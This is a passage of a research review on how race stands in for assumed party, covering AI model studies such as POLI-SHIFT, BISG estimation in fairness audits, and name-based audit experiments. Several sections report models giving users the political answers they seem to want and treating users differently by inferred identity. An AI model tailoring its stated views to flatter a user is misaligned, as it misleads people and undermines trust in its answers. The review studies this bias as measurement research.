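| Gemma 3 27B | +0.90 | −0.57 | +0.13 | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +0.51 | −0.61 | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Mistral Large | +0.71 | −0.26 | +0.11 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | +0.87 | −0.60 | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.46 | −0.16 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.51 | −0.17 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

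Seven of the eight models gave Black users slightly more liberal answers than White users, consistent with the stereotype. That shift was 8 to 29 percent as large as the shift for a user who said they were liberal. The eighth model, Claude Haiku 5.5, gave its most liberal answers to White users.

The models did not follow the stereotype for Hispanic users. They gave them almost the same answers as White users, even though Hispanic Americans are more Democratic than White Americans. In the six open-weight (downloadable) models, the largest liberal shift relative to White users was usually for Jewish users, whom the study counts as a racial category, and ranged from 0.11 to 0.22 points.

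Some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. The same questions and user descriptions appear many times in the data, which makes ordinary margins of error too narrow. When the researchers corrected for this, 18 of the 69 statistically significant race effects were no longer significant.

The averages also combine three countries and topics as different as gun control, Brexit and Indigenous rights, so even a clear difference between Black and White users does not directly measure what the models assume about Black Americans.

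Race also affected how often some models gave a usable answer. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 failed to give one to 22 percent of White users, compared with 18 percent of users overall. Llama 4 Scout failed for 12 percent of White users and 8 percent overall. The researchers repeated the failed questions up to five times, so most of these differences do not appear in the table.

### Whether stated ideology hides an effect of race

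POLI-SHIFT does not test what happens when a user mentions race but gives no information about ideology. Each of its 2,700 users is liberal, conservative or ideologically neutral, and the published examples of user descriptions don't include a neutral one. If neutral users explicitly say they are neutral, that is also information about their politics, and a model has less reason to guess from race.

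Once a user says they are conservative, their race adds little information about their politics. Even a model that relied heavily on racial stereotypes could then give Black and White conservatives nearly the same answers. The small effect of race in this study is therefore compatible with a larger effect when the prompt gives no other information about the user's politics.

The race figures are averages over the three ideologies, so the effect of race could be larger for one of them. If race mattered only for neutral users, its effect among them would be three times the average. For Llama 4 Scout, that would be a difference of 0.45 points between Black and White users, close to the 0.51 points for a user who says they are liberal. There is no evidence that the effect is concentrated this way, but Macmillan-Scott and colleagues do not report the effect of race for neutral users separately,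 so it cannot be ruled out from the published figures.

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, told 13 models a user's political type, showed them an opinion the user had written, or did both. Doing both generally moved a model's answers by less than the sum of the separate effects, which gives some reason to think that the two kinds of information overlap. The models that reacted most to an opinion were not always the ones that reacted most to a political type, so a test of one cannot replace a test of the other.

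Fu and colleagues also tested race in combination with other traits. They took their user identities from Pew's political typology, which sorts Americans by their values. One identity, "Faith and Flag Conservatives", described a group that is mostly White, older and Republican. A model that gave this user conservative answers could have been responding to any of those details, most likely the political ones.

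### Why the results differ between tasks

The persona study and POLI-SHIFT both tested Llama 4 Scout, and their results seem to conflict. Löhr and colleagues found that the model's economic score was the same for all four ethnic personas. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found a larger difference between Black and White users in this model than in any of the other seven.

The persona test was probably too coarse to detect an effect of that size. A shift of 0.15 is about 4 percent of the range of a five-point scale. The same proportion of Löhr and colleagues' scale would be about 0.075, less than the effect of changing a single answer. POLI-SHIFT could detect the shift because it collected almost 290,000 answers from this model and allowed more choices than agreeing or disagreeing. The absence of racial differences in the persona test is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores race.

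The tasks also differ in what the model is given besides race. When the prompt says only that a persona is White, any political difference between personas has to come from race. In most simulated surveys, the prompt also includes party, and the model can rely on that instead. In POLI-SHIFT, the model is given the user's ideology and asked for its own answer, so even if it has learned that Black Americans usually vote Democratic, that need not affect what it says about military aid.

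The studies also measure bias against different baselines. Jeoung and colleagues used real opinions, so a model did badly if it exaggerated a real difference. Löhr and colleagues measured how far personas moved a model from its usual answers and did not check whether the personas resembled real groups. Their Llama-4 personas showed no economic stereotyping by that measure, but they simulated Americans poorly, because the White, Black, Latino and Asian personas all came out equally far to the left.

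## Party registration as evidence of race in statistical audits

People who audit a bank or an advertising platform for racial bias often do not know the race of its customers. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of American credit card and car loan companies, which must show that they do not discriminate by race but generally may not ask applicants their race. Auditors therefore estimate race from other records, which can include party registration. This is the party on a person's official voter record, and it may differ from the party they identify with. The expectation that Black voters are Democrats then becomes an explicit prior in the auditor's formula.

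### Adding party to surname and address

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It takes census figures on the racial make-up of common surnames and of small areas, and combines them with Bayes' rule:

P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(address | race)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the auditor calculates the right-hand side for each race and then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. The formula is valid only if surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. For example, a White person called Smith must be as likely as any other White person to live in a given place.

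Imai and Khanna (2016), in *Improving Ecological Inference by Predicting Individual Ethnicity from Voter Registration Records*, added party registration:

P(race | surname, address, party) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(address | race) × P(party | race)

The method must now also assume that party is unrelated to surname and address among people of the same race. This is wrong for address, because White voters in big cities are more Democratic than White voters in the countryside. Imai and Khanna also tried a version that lets each race's party support vary by place and estimates it from the voter file. In their *Supplementary Appendix*, that version did slightly worse than the simple one, which took each race's party support from a Gallup poll.

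They tested the method on 9.2 million Florida voters who had stated their own race, giving each voter the most probable label. These are the error rates, in percent. A census block is the smallest area for which the census publishes figures.

| | Surname | Surname and block | Surname, block and party |
|---|---|---|---|
| All voters with a wrong label | 21.5 | 15.2 | 14.5 |
| Black voters not labelled Black | 83.9 | 32.0 | 24.9 |
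| Other voters labelled Black | 1.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| White voters not labelled White | 4.7 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Latino voters not labelled Latino | 19.3 | 15.5 | 16.2 |

Address accounts for most of the improvement. Adding party lowers the overall error rate by less than one percentage point, but it identifies more than a fifth of the Black voters whom surname and block alone had missed. It also makes the results for Latino voters slightly worse.

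In *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, Argyle and Barber (2024) repeated the test on 2018 voter files, using larger areas (census tracts). Even with party included, the method missed about a third of Black voters in both Florida and North Carolina. Many Black and White Americans share surnames such as Johnson, so the estimate depends heavily on the neighbourhood, and the method usually labels a Black person with mostly White neighbours "White". In the richest tracts, the version without party missed nearly every Black voter.

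### Who gets the wrong label

Take 1,000 voters whose surnames and addresses each give a 30 percent chance of being Black and a 70 percent chance of being White. Suppose that 80 percent of Black voters and 30 percent of White voters register as Democrats, and 5 percent and 45 percent as Republicans. For a Democrat, the chance of being Black rises to

(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.24 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 53 percent

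For a Republican, it falls to 0.015 ÷ 0.33, or about 4.5 percent.

| | Black voters | White voters | Chance of being Black | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 240 | 210 | 53% | Black |
| Republicans | 15 | 315 | 4.5% | White |
| Other or no party | 45 | 175 | 20% | White |

An auditor who ignored party would label all 1,000 people White and be wrong about 300 of them, while one who used party would be wrong about 270. This is slightly more accurate, but the labels now record only who is a Democrat. The auditor labels all 210 White Democrats as Black and all 15 Black Republicans as White.

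Party changes fewer labels when surname and address indicate race more clearly. Still, with these figures the method labels a Democrat "Black" whenever surname and address imply a probability above 27 percent, while a Republican needs a probability above 90 percent. The method is therefore most likely to mislabel Black Republicans and White Democrats.

The labels also depend on which party figures the auditor uses. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel 2026) uses a sample of North Carolina voters in which 73 percent of Black voters and 20 percent of White voters were registered Democrats. With those figures, the Democrat in the example has a 61 percent chance of being Black. With Pew's 2026 national figures for party identification, which are 73 percent for Black voters and 39 percent for White voters, the chance is 45 percent, and every Democrat in the example is labeled White.

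### How a gap can grow, shrink or change direction

Suppose an advertising system shows a job advertisement to some of these 1,000 people, and an auditor wants to know whether Black and White people were equally likely to see it. The auditor can weight people by the probabilities instead of labelling them, so that each Democrat counts as 53 percent of a Black person and 47 percent of a White person. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, that the auditor would find for three invented systems.

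| Who sees the advertisement | True gap | Gap using labels | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of Democrats, 10% of everyone else | Black people +5 | Black people +10 | Black people +5 |
| 20% of White people, 10% of Black people | White people +10 | White people +4 | White people +2 |
| 20% of White and 15% of Black Democrats; 10% of other White and 5% of other Black people | 0 | Black people +8 | Black people +4 |

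A system that responds only to party still produces a real racial gap, because Black people are more likely to be Democrats, but using labels makes the gap look twice as large. When the system responds only to race, both methods miss most of the gap. The result for the last system is the most misleading, because an auditor would conclude that it favoured Black people, although they were less likely to see the advertisement than White people of the same party.

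Chen, Kallus and colleagues explain when weighting works. For each group, the error in the estimated rate is

error = −(average covariance between race and outcome among people with the same records) ÷ (group's share of the population)

"Records" means the data used in the estimate, such as surname, address and party. The covariance is zero if people with the same records get the same treatment on average, regardless of race. This holds for the system that responds only to party, so weighting gives the right answer. For the system that responds only to race, the average covariance for Black people is −0.0162. Dividing by 0.3 gives an error of 5.4 percentage points, so the estimate for Black people is 15.4 percent instead of the correct 10 percent.

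Errors in labels are harder to predict. In one of Chen, Kallus and colleagues' examples, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poor one has the reverse. The true gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points. An auditor who labels everyone by the majority group in their neighbourhood will find a gap of 100 points, because the neighbourhood determines both the label and the loan. Party likewise affects both the label and the outcome when an auditor uses it to infer race and the system also responds to it.

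Chen, Kallus and colleagues estimated race from location alone in about 17 million mortgage applications. Assigning each applicant a single race overstated the racial gaps in approval, while weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each race understated them. Such errors can have legal consequences. The US consumer finance regulator used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a car lender, and critics argued that the method exaggerates disparities.

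### Audits of advertising delivery

Advertisers choose whom they want to reach, but the platform's algorithm decides which of those people see each advertisement. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) describes how Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues showed that the algorithm can introduce bias. They ran pairs of advertisements at the same time for the same audience, so that competition from other advertisers and differences in who was online affected both equally. Job and housing advertisements reached different mixes of races and genders even when the advertiser had targeted all groups equally.

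Auditors have usually built these audiences from public voter lists that record race, but only a few states have such lists. Imana and colleagues tested BISG, without party registration, as an alternative for other states. They applied it to 100,000 North Carolina voters and labelled a voter as a given race when the estimated probability exceeded 50 percent. Of the voters labelled Black, 47 percent were White, and of those labelled White, 14 percent were Black.

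They proved that, under their assumptions, such errors always make a skew look smaller and never create one. Suppose one advertisement reaches 8.7 percent of Black people and 11.3 percent of White people, and a neutral one reaches 10 percent of both. In an audience that is truly half Black and half White, the Black share of viewers differs by 6.5 points between the two advertisements. With the North Carolina error rates, and with people of other races treated like White people, the auditor would see a difference of about 2.2 points. Detecting a difference a third as large takes roughly nine times as many viewers.

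Imana and colleagues propose a correction that estimates how many viewers of each advertisement are mislabeled and adjusts the totals. In simulations, the corrected audit detected skews that the uncorrected audit missed. However, both the proof and the correction assume that the algorithm responds to people's actual race. If it responded to their politics instead, and the auditor had used party to infer race, the labeling errors could exaggerate the racial skew, as they do for the first system in the table.

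The same uncertainty affects attempts to fix the problem. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to reduce bias in the delivery of housing, job and credit advertisements. It used BISG to estimate the racial make-up of their audiences. Imana and colleagues could not tell whether Meta's system accounts for BISG's errors.

### When rough estimates are good enough

An auditor usually needs accurate group averages rather than a correct answer for every person. Imai and Khanna used their probabilities to estimate turnout in Florida's 25 congressional districts, and underestimated Black turnout by an average of only 0.6 percentage points. A standard method that uses only precinct totals underestimated it by 15 points. Their method worked because people it wrongly classified as Black turned out at about the same rate as Black people it missed. This is much less likely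 to be true of an outcome linked to party.

Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024), in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, make the strongest case for including party. They used North Carolina voters of known race to learn the racial make-up of each party's supporters in each area, then estimated the racial make-up of the parties among other voters in the state. Their estimates were almost exact, while standard BISG was consistently wrong in the same direction. But they knew the race of about 100,000 voters from the same state, and most auditors lack comparable data. An auditor who takes party support from a poll and then measures how party differs by race will mostly reproduce the poll's figures.

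### Leaving party out

An auditor who leaves party out avoids turning race labels into party labels, but may miss much of any racial gap associated with party. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues tested this on North Carolina voters in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) by estimating the difference between the shares of Black and White voters registered as Democrats. The true gap was 54.6 percentage points, but weighting by BISG probabilities gave 24.1. Pipal and colleagues, who also left party out, found that weighting by probabilities understated the gap by 58 to 81 percent and using labels understated it by 36 to 65 percent, so probabilities are not always better than labels.

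Newer ways of labelling people have not solved this problem. Pipal and colleagues also asked a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to name each voter's race. Of the labels it gave, 89 percent were correct, but it gave no usable label for half of the voters, including three quarters of the Black voters. Its labels still understated the party gap by 36 percent.

McCartan and colleagues' own method, BIRDiE, does much better. It relies on the assumption that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. Suppose 10 percent of the people with one surname are Black and 35 percent are Democrats, while 60 percent of the people with another surname are Black and 60 percent are Democrats. If everyone else is White, there are two equations:

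0.1 × Black rate + 0.9 × White rate = 0.35

0.6 × Black rate + 0.4 × White rate = 0.60

The only solution is that 80 percent of Black people and 30 percent of White people are Democrats, a gap of 50 points. If the two surnames are equally common, weighting would give a gap of only 14 points. BIRDiE applies this reasoning to thousands of surnames at once. It estimated the gap in North Carolina at 48.5 points, and in Pipal and colleagues' sample its estimate was within 3 points of the true figure.

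BIRDiE is less reliable when surnames predict party support within a racial group. For example, Vietnamese and Indian Americans are both counted as Asian but differ in party support, and their surnames often distinguish them. The method also needs an outcome for each person, while advertising platforms report only totals.

### Checking against self-reported race

Auditors can measure the errors wherever people have stated their own race. Imai and Khanna list seven Southern states that ask for race on voter registration cards, but *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) notes that the vast majority of states, including California, do not collect it. Error rates from North Carolina may not apply in California because the two states differ in racial mix, surnames and neighbourhoods. Imana and colleagues advise auditors to measure the errors again for each place and method.

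Knowing people's actual race removes the misclassification, but the auditor still needs to know their party to explain a gap. The last system in the table has no overall racial gap, even when every label is correct. The auditor has to compare Black and White people within the same party to find that Black people were 5 points less likely to see the advertisement.

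## How names, personas and the assumed questioner mix race with politics

An experimenter who replaces the name Emily with Latoya usually wants to change only the race that readers perceive. But readers may also picture someone poorer, younger or more likely to vote Democratic, and any of these beliefs could affect how they respond. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) call two versions of a text information equivalent if switching between them changes what readers believe about the trait under study and nothing else that matters to the response.

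Random assignment does not guarantee this. It makes the two groups of readers alike, but not the two people they imagine. If the effects simply add up, the gap between a Black and a White name is

gap = effect of race + (difference in the assumed chance of being a Democrat) × (effect of being a Democrat) + similar terms for class, age and other beliefs

Dafoe and colleagues tested the problem on a different topic. They told 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, describing it to some as a democracy and to others as a non-democracy. They then asked about ten background features, such as the country's region and main religion. In the simplest version, the label changed beliefs about all ten, in the direction real-world patterns would suggest. Asking people to think about the scenario in the abstract did not help. Adding details about the country mostly corrected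 the beliefs those details covered.

The best remedy was a story in which a gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy, and chance decided whether the president survived or died and a military coup followed. Nobody can write a similar story about race, because people do not acquire a race by chance partway through life.

The researchers also repeated an experiment about welfare applicants called Emily or Latoya. Giving each applicant a rating as a worker made participants' beliefs about the two more similar on most points, including work history and criminal record. Their beliefs still differed on whether the applicant had grown up poor and would soon have another child. The samples were small, with 156 people in the version without the rating and 312 in the version with it.

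### Emails to state legislators

Butler and Broockman (2011), in *Do Politicians Racially Discriminate Against Constituents?*, varied race and party separately. In October 2008 they emailed 4,859 state legislators in 44 states to ask how to register to vote. Each legislator got one email, from either "Jake Mueller" or "DeShawn Jackson". The sender also asked about voting in future Democratic primaries, Republican primaries or just primaries, with the wording chosen at random.

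When the email mentioned no party, 60.5 percent of legislators replied to Jake and 55.3 percent to DeShawn. The table shows the gap in percentage points, and negative numbers mean DeShawn received fewer replies.

| | No party | Republican primary | Democratic primary |
|---|---|---|---|
| All legislators | −5.1 | −2.1 | +1.9 |
| Republican legislators | −8.1 | −5.1 | −4.5 |
| Democratic legislators | −2.7 | +0.2 | +7.2 |

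Across all the emails that mentioned a party, the gap was only 0.1 points. That average combines a 4.8-point gap in Jake's favour among Republicans with a 3.7-point gap in DeShawn's favour among Democrats, so it doesn't show that legislators had been reacting to DeShawn's likely party and stopped once they knew it. The change from 5.1 points to 0.1 is also not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce a change that large about one time in ten with samples of this size.

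The formula above gives a rough estimate of how much of the 8.1-point gap inferred party could explain. Republican legislators were 4.3 points more likely to answer someone interested in a Republican primary than someone interested in a Democratic one. In Kentucky's voter file, Butler and Broockman found eight registered Democrats for every Republican among people called DeShawn, and an even split among those called Jake or Jacob. If legislators knew this, they would put the chance of being a Democrat at 89 percent for DeShawn and 50 percent for Jake. Multiplying the difference of 0.39 by 4.3 gives 1.7 points, about a fifth of the gap.

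Democratic legislators replied to 52.4 percent of DeShawn's emails when the emails named no party and 59.9 percent when they mentioned a Democratic primary. This suggests that the legislators had not already assumed he was a Democrat, because the mention should then have made little difference.

The legislators' own race mattered more than their party. When the email mentioned no party, White Democrats replied to DeShawn 6.8 percentage points less often than to Jake, and White Republicans 7.6 points less often. Democrats from racial minorities replied to DeShawn 16.5 points more often. If White Democrats had been favouring likely supporters of their party, they would have replied to DeShawn more often than to Jake. The researchers could not randomise legislators' race, though, so some other difference between these legislators may explain the results.

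The design also has a flaw, identified in *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry in Exposure* (Leavitt and Rivera-Burgos, 2024). Legislators could see the sender's name in their inbox, but they learned the party only if they opened the email. A legislator who ignored the email because they assumed DeShawn was a Democrat would never see that he was asking about a Republican primary. So the gap that remains when the email states a party could still come from assumptions about party, and the 1.7-point estimate may be too low.

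Leavitt and Rivera-Burgos propose putting the party in the subject line, or writing an email that people will open equally often whoever sends it. Tests of language models can avoid the problem more easily, because a model receives the whole prompt before it starts to answer.

### What else a name conveys

In *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, Landgrave and Weller (2021) had online volunteers rate 12 men's names, with about 65 ratings for each. They then used the names in emails to 4,460 state legislators. The volunteers mostly agreed on race but differed on other traits, such as class and citizenship. Forty-five percent thought Jamal Gaines was working class, compared with 22 percent for Kobe Jefferson and 12 percent for Ethan Miller. Only 52 percent thought Michael Gonzalez was a natural-born citizen, compared with 84 percent for Ethan Miller.

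Legislators replied less often to names that more volunteers considered working class, even within the same racial group. Landgrave and Weller estimate that a 22-point difference in that share, like the one between Kobe Jefferson and Jamal Gaines, goes with a reply rate about 6 points lower. The experiment used only four names per racial group, so something else about the names could easily have produced this pattern. It also found no statistically significant gap between Black and White names overall, though legislators replied less often to Hispanic names. The 2008 result may therefore not describe legislators ten years later.

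The volunteers did not rate the names for party, but there is some evidence that party matters little here. In a 2010 experiment with 123 names, legislators' reply rates within each racial group of names were not clearly linked to the party registration or wealth of real people with the same first names. But each group had only 35 to 46 names, too few to detect a weak link, and legislators may not know how people named Luke or Precious tend to vote.

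Telling readers a person's class does not fully solve the problem. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, by Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, reports five studies with about 11,500 participants in total. Participants thought people with typically Black names had less education and lower incomes. Even when participants knew how much education a person had, they placed Black people in a lower social class than White people.

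Researchers can now use published ratings to choose names. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides the perceived race of 1,000 first names and ratings of 336 of them on 26 other characteristics. *The Perception of Names in Experimental Studies on Ethnic Origin* (Ghekiere, Martiniello and colleagues, 2025) reports how people in several European countries perceive names. Researchers can use ratings like these to match Black and White names on perceived class. Matching them on perceived party is harder, because there may be no name that most Americans associate with both Black people and Republicans.

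### Names in tests of language models

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025), in *What's in a Name?*, tested GPT-4 and several other models with 40 names. They chose first names, such as Jake and DaShawn, that Americans strongly associate with White or Black people. They put each name into 42 requests for advice and ran every combination 100 times, which produced 168,000 answers from GPT-4.

The requests covered 14 situations, each in three versions. The first gave no details, the second added a description, and the third included both a description and a relevant number, such as a bicycle's market value or the money a candidate had raised. The table shows GPT-4's average answers for White names and then Black names.

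| | No details | Description | Description and number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First offer for a bicycle | $154, $74 | $342, $338 | $394, $394 |
| First offer for a house | $348,488, $351,640 | $302,528, $275,710 | $449,675, $449,412 |
| Chance of winning a Chicago council seat | 43%, 43% | 43%, 43% | 52%, 45% |

More information nearly removed the price gap for the bicycle, but a description of the house created one. Some of GPT-4's answers included an explicit assumption that the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood, so the name affected the price through the assumed location.

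In the election question, a gap appeared only when the prompt included how much money the candidate had raised. The prompt never gave the candidate's party. Chicago votes heavily Democratic, so assuming the Black candidate was a Democrat might have led the model to rate that candidate's chances higher, not lower. The gap could reflect assumptions about donors, opponents or race itself, and the test cannot distinguish among them.

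All the Black names had the surname Washington, and all the White names had the surname Becker. Using 20 first names for each group limits the influence of any one unusual first name, but it does not rule out an effect of the surname.

Salinas and colleagues say that they measured the effect of names, not of race. They connect this to the distinction in US law between disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of their race, and disparate impact, which is a practice that disadvantages one group without good reason. A name test can provide evidence of disparate impact whatever the model has inferred from the name. Someone called DaShawn who gets worse advice is no better off if the cause is an assumption about class or party, but a developer needs to know the cause to fix the problem.

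The test by Wang, Brignac and colleagues had the same weakness, because its "White" names led the models to portray most of the people as Jewish.

Stating race outright in a persona prompt avoids the surname and some class signals, but not the assumptions about party. "You are a Black woman" suggests a Democrat as strongly as a name does, and possibly more strongly, because the race is certain.

### The questioner a model assumes

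A model may also assume something about the person asking when the prompt mentions nobody. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel asked whether this affects standard tests of political bias through sycophancy, a model's tendency to give people the answers they seem to want.

The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 in April 2026. It used the 62 propositions of the Political Compass, 25 questions from Pew's political typology and 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys. The models first answered everything without an introduction. They then answered the Political Compass and typology questions again, together with the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties, under six conditions. This gave 30,990 responses.

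In one condition, the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat." Of the remaining four, one had no introduction, and the others introduced the questioner as a university researcher, a researcher at the progressive Center for American Progress, or a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation.

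For the survey questions, the researchers compared each answer with those of real Democrats and Republicans using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the list of options for one set to match the other. For example, a question might have four ordered options, which 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent of Democrats choose, and 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of Republicans. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model that picks the second option is 0.25 from the Democrats and 0.40 from the Republicans. If it picks the third, the distances are 0.45 and 0.27, so changing the answer by one option makes it closer to the Republicans than to the Democrats.

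Here are the results for the 500 most divisive questions, across the six models.

| Person asking | Share of answers closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Nobody stated | 70–77% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative introduction cut the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, while the progressive one raised it by 10 to 17. The university researcher changed it by no more than 5 points. On the Political Compass, five of the six models moved from left to right of centre for the conservative Republican, while GPT-4o stayed on the left.

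### Why the movement was lopsided

Törnberg and Schimmel report that the models moved eight times as far right as left, based on an average move of 0.081 towards Republicans and 0.010 towards Democrats. The ratio depends on the measure. It was about 13 when they measured both moves by distance from Democrats, and it is closer to three when measured in shares of answers.

A ceiling effect explains part of the difference. A model that is already closer to Democrats on 75 percent of questions can move at most 25 points further toward them, but 75 points away. The two effects are much more alike when measured as shares of the largest possible shift. The progressive introduction produced between a third and three quarters of the possible rise, and the conservative one produced between about a third and nine tenths of the possible fall.

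The researchers found that models further left without an introduction tended to move further right for the conservative, with a correlation of 0.80. They argue that this fits adjustment to the questioner better than resistance to conservative views. The correlation is weak evidence for this because both quantities include the starting point. If every model gave the conservative the same answers, those that began further left would have to move further. The correlation also falls just short of statistical significance, with only six models.

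Their main explanation is that the models already assume a questioner who wants Democratic answers. Asked to describe the person behind the 30 most divisive questions, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure in 94 percent of descriptions. In a separate test, the models said the questioner wanted the answer most typical of Democrats 75 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the progressive and 19 percent for the conservative.

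Other results from the same tests fit this explanation less well. The models placed the unnamed questioner at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), near the middle. They may have been reporting their own preferred answer as the one the questioner wanted. When the prompt introduced the questioner as an "ordinary American", a retiree or a student, the models' answers stayed nearly as close to those of Democrats. If the answers leaned left mainly because they were tailored to an academic, introducing an ordinary American should have changed them more.

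The conservative introduction is also ambiguous, because a model could read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one, which would make it a persona prompt. The Heritage Foundation introduction is not ambiguous in this way, and it moved answers in the same direction but by less. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that some of the effect probably comes from models treating the words as an instruction.

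The experiment shows that the person asking can greatly change a model's political answers. It cannot show how a model would answer without an implied questioner, because every prompt suggests one. It also covers only American politics, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released newer models since.

None of the introductions mentioned race, so any claim that models treat Black and White users differently because they assume different parties is a hypothesis. It can be tested. Because the progressive introduction changed the answers little, the hypothesis predicts that a Black user whom the model took for a Democrat should get nearly the same answers as an unidentified user, while a White user whom it took for a possible Republican should get more conservative ones. The racial gap would then come mostly from the answers to White users.

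The gap could be large. In Pew's 2026 figures, 54 percent of White adults and 14 percent of Black adults are Republican or lean Republican, a difference of 40 points. If a model shifted in proportion to the chance that a user is Republican, and as far for any Republican as these models did for a conservative one (28 to 62 points), the gap would be 40 percent of that shift, or 11 to 25 points. POLI-SHIFT found only small effects of race, but its users also stated their ideology.

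### Separating race from assumed party

A test could separate the effects of race and party by combining every race with every party. For example, the same question could come from a Black or a White user who says they are a Democrat, says they are a Republican, or mentions no party. Without Black Republicans and White Democrats, race and party would always change together. The test should also include users who mention neither race nor party, as a baseline to show which group's answers change.

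The questions need to allow answers to shift in either direction. Half of the test could state race explicitly, and the other half could use names, with several first names and surnames for each group.

These invented scores show what three models might do. Zero is the most liberal average answer and 100 the most conservative.

| | No party: White, Black | Democrat: White, Black | Republican: White, Black |
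|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40, 32 | 28, 28 | 52, 52 |
| Model B | 40, 32 | 32, 24 | 56, 48 |
| Model C | 40, 32 | 26, 32 | 54, 48 |

When the user mentions no party, all three models show the same 8-point gap between their scores for White and Black users. In Model A the gap disappears when the user states a party. Without a stated party, Model A's score for the White user is halfway between its scores for White Democrats and White Republicans, while its score for the Black user is much closer to the Democratic one. Both results are consistent with the model assuming a party from the user's race. In Model B the gap stays at 8 points even when the user states a party, so assumed party cannot explain it.

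Model C resembles the legislators. Its racial gap averages zero across the two parties, but White Democrats get more liberal answers than Black Democrats, and White Republicans get more conservative answers than Black Republicans. An auditor who reported only the average would miss that the model reacts more strongly to a White user's party than to a Black user's.

Comparing two gaps takes more data than measuring one. If each gap has a margin of error of 3 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 4.2. Running the same few questions thousands of times would not help much, because the result could still depend on those questions. More questions and more names would help more.

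### What controlling for party can hide

Model A's pattern does not prove that the model had assumed a party. Any strong political statement might overwhelm the effect of race, just as simulated Black Republicans sometimes answered much like other Republicans. The auditor could ask the model, in a separate conversation, which party the user probably supports. This is a version of the checks Dafoe and colleagues recommend. The auditor could also test the effect of adding a fact with no political meaning, such as the user's favourite meal. If that also removed the gap, party would not be the explanation.

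Model B's pattern also has more than one possible explanation. The model might associate Black and White Democrats with different ideologies. Stating ideology in the prompt would help control for this, but the model could still associate the two groups with different classes, religions or regions.

Adding a control can even create a difference. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of placing their imaginary country in the Middle East, which fixes its location but makes people's beliefs about its religion depend more on whether it is a democracy. Similarly, a model might treat a Black Republican as unusually committed to the party because so few Black Americans belong to it. It could then give that user more conservative answers than it gives a White Republican, even if it had no such tendency when the user mentioned only race.

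Most people do not state their party when they ask a chatbot for help. If a model assumes a party and answers them differently because of it, they experience the 8-point gap, and a test that always states the party would miss it. Experiments in which stating a candidate's party removed the race gap have the same limit, although voters usually know a candidate's party.

### The developers' own tests

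OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political even-handedness in October and November 2025. OpenAI's test uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from liberal to conservative. Anthropic's uses 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair requests the same kind of help for opposing political sides, such as arguments for the Democratic and Republican positions on health care. The test compares how fully the model helps each side, whether it acknowledges other views and how often it refuses.

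Both tests vary the politics of the request, not the race or name of the person making it. A model could therefore do well on them and still give Black and White users different answers to the same neutral question. The tests measure even-handedness, or whether a model writes equally good arguments for both parties, whereas the questionnaires that Törnberg and Schimmel used measure sycophancy, or whether a model changes its stated opinion to suit each user.

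An auditor could add race to the paired prompts by sending each pair three times, once as a Black user, once as a White user and once with no race given. For Anthropic's set, that would take 8,100 prompts. The most revealing cases would be conservative requests from Black users and liberal requests from White users. If a model refused the conservative request more often when the user was Black, or added more objections to its answer, it would be treating the same request differently because of the user's race.
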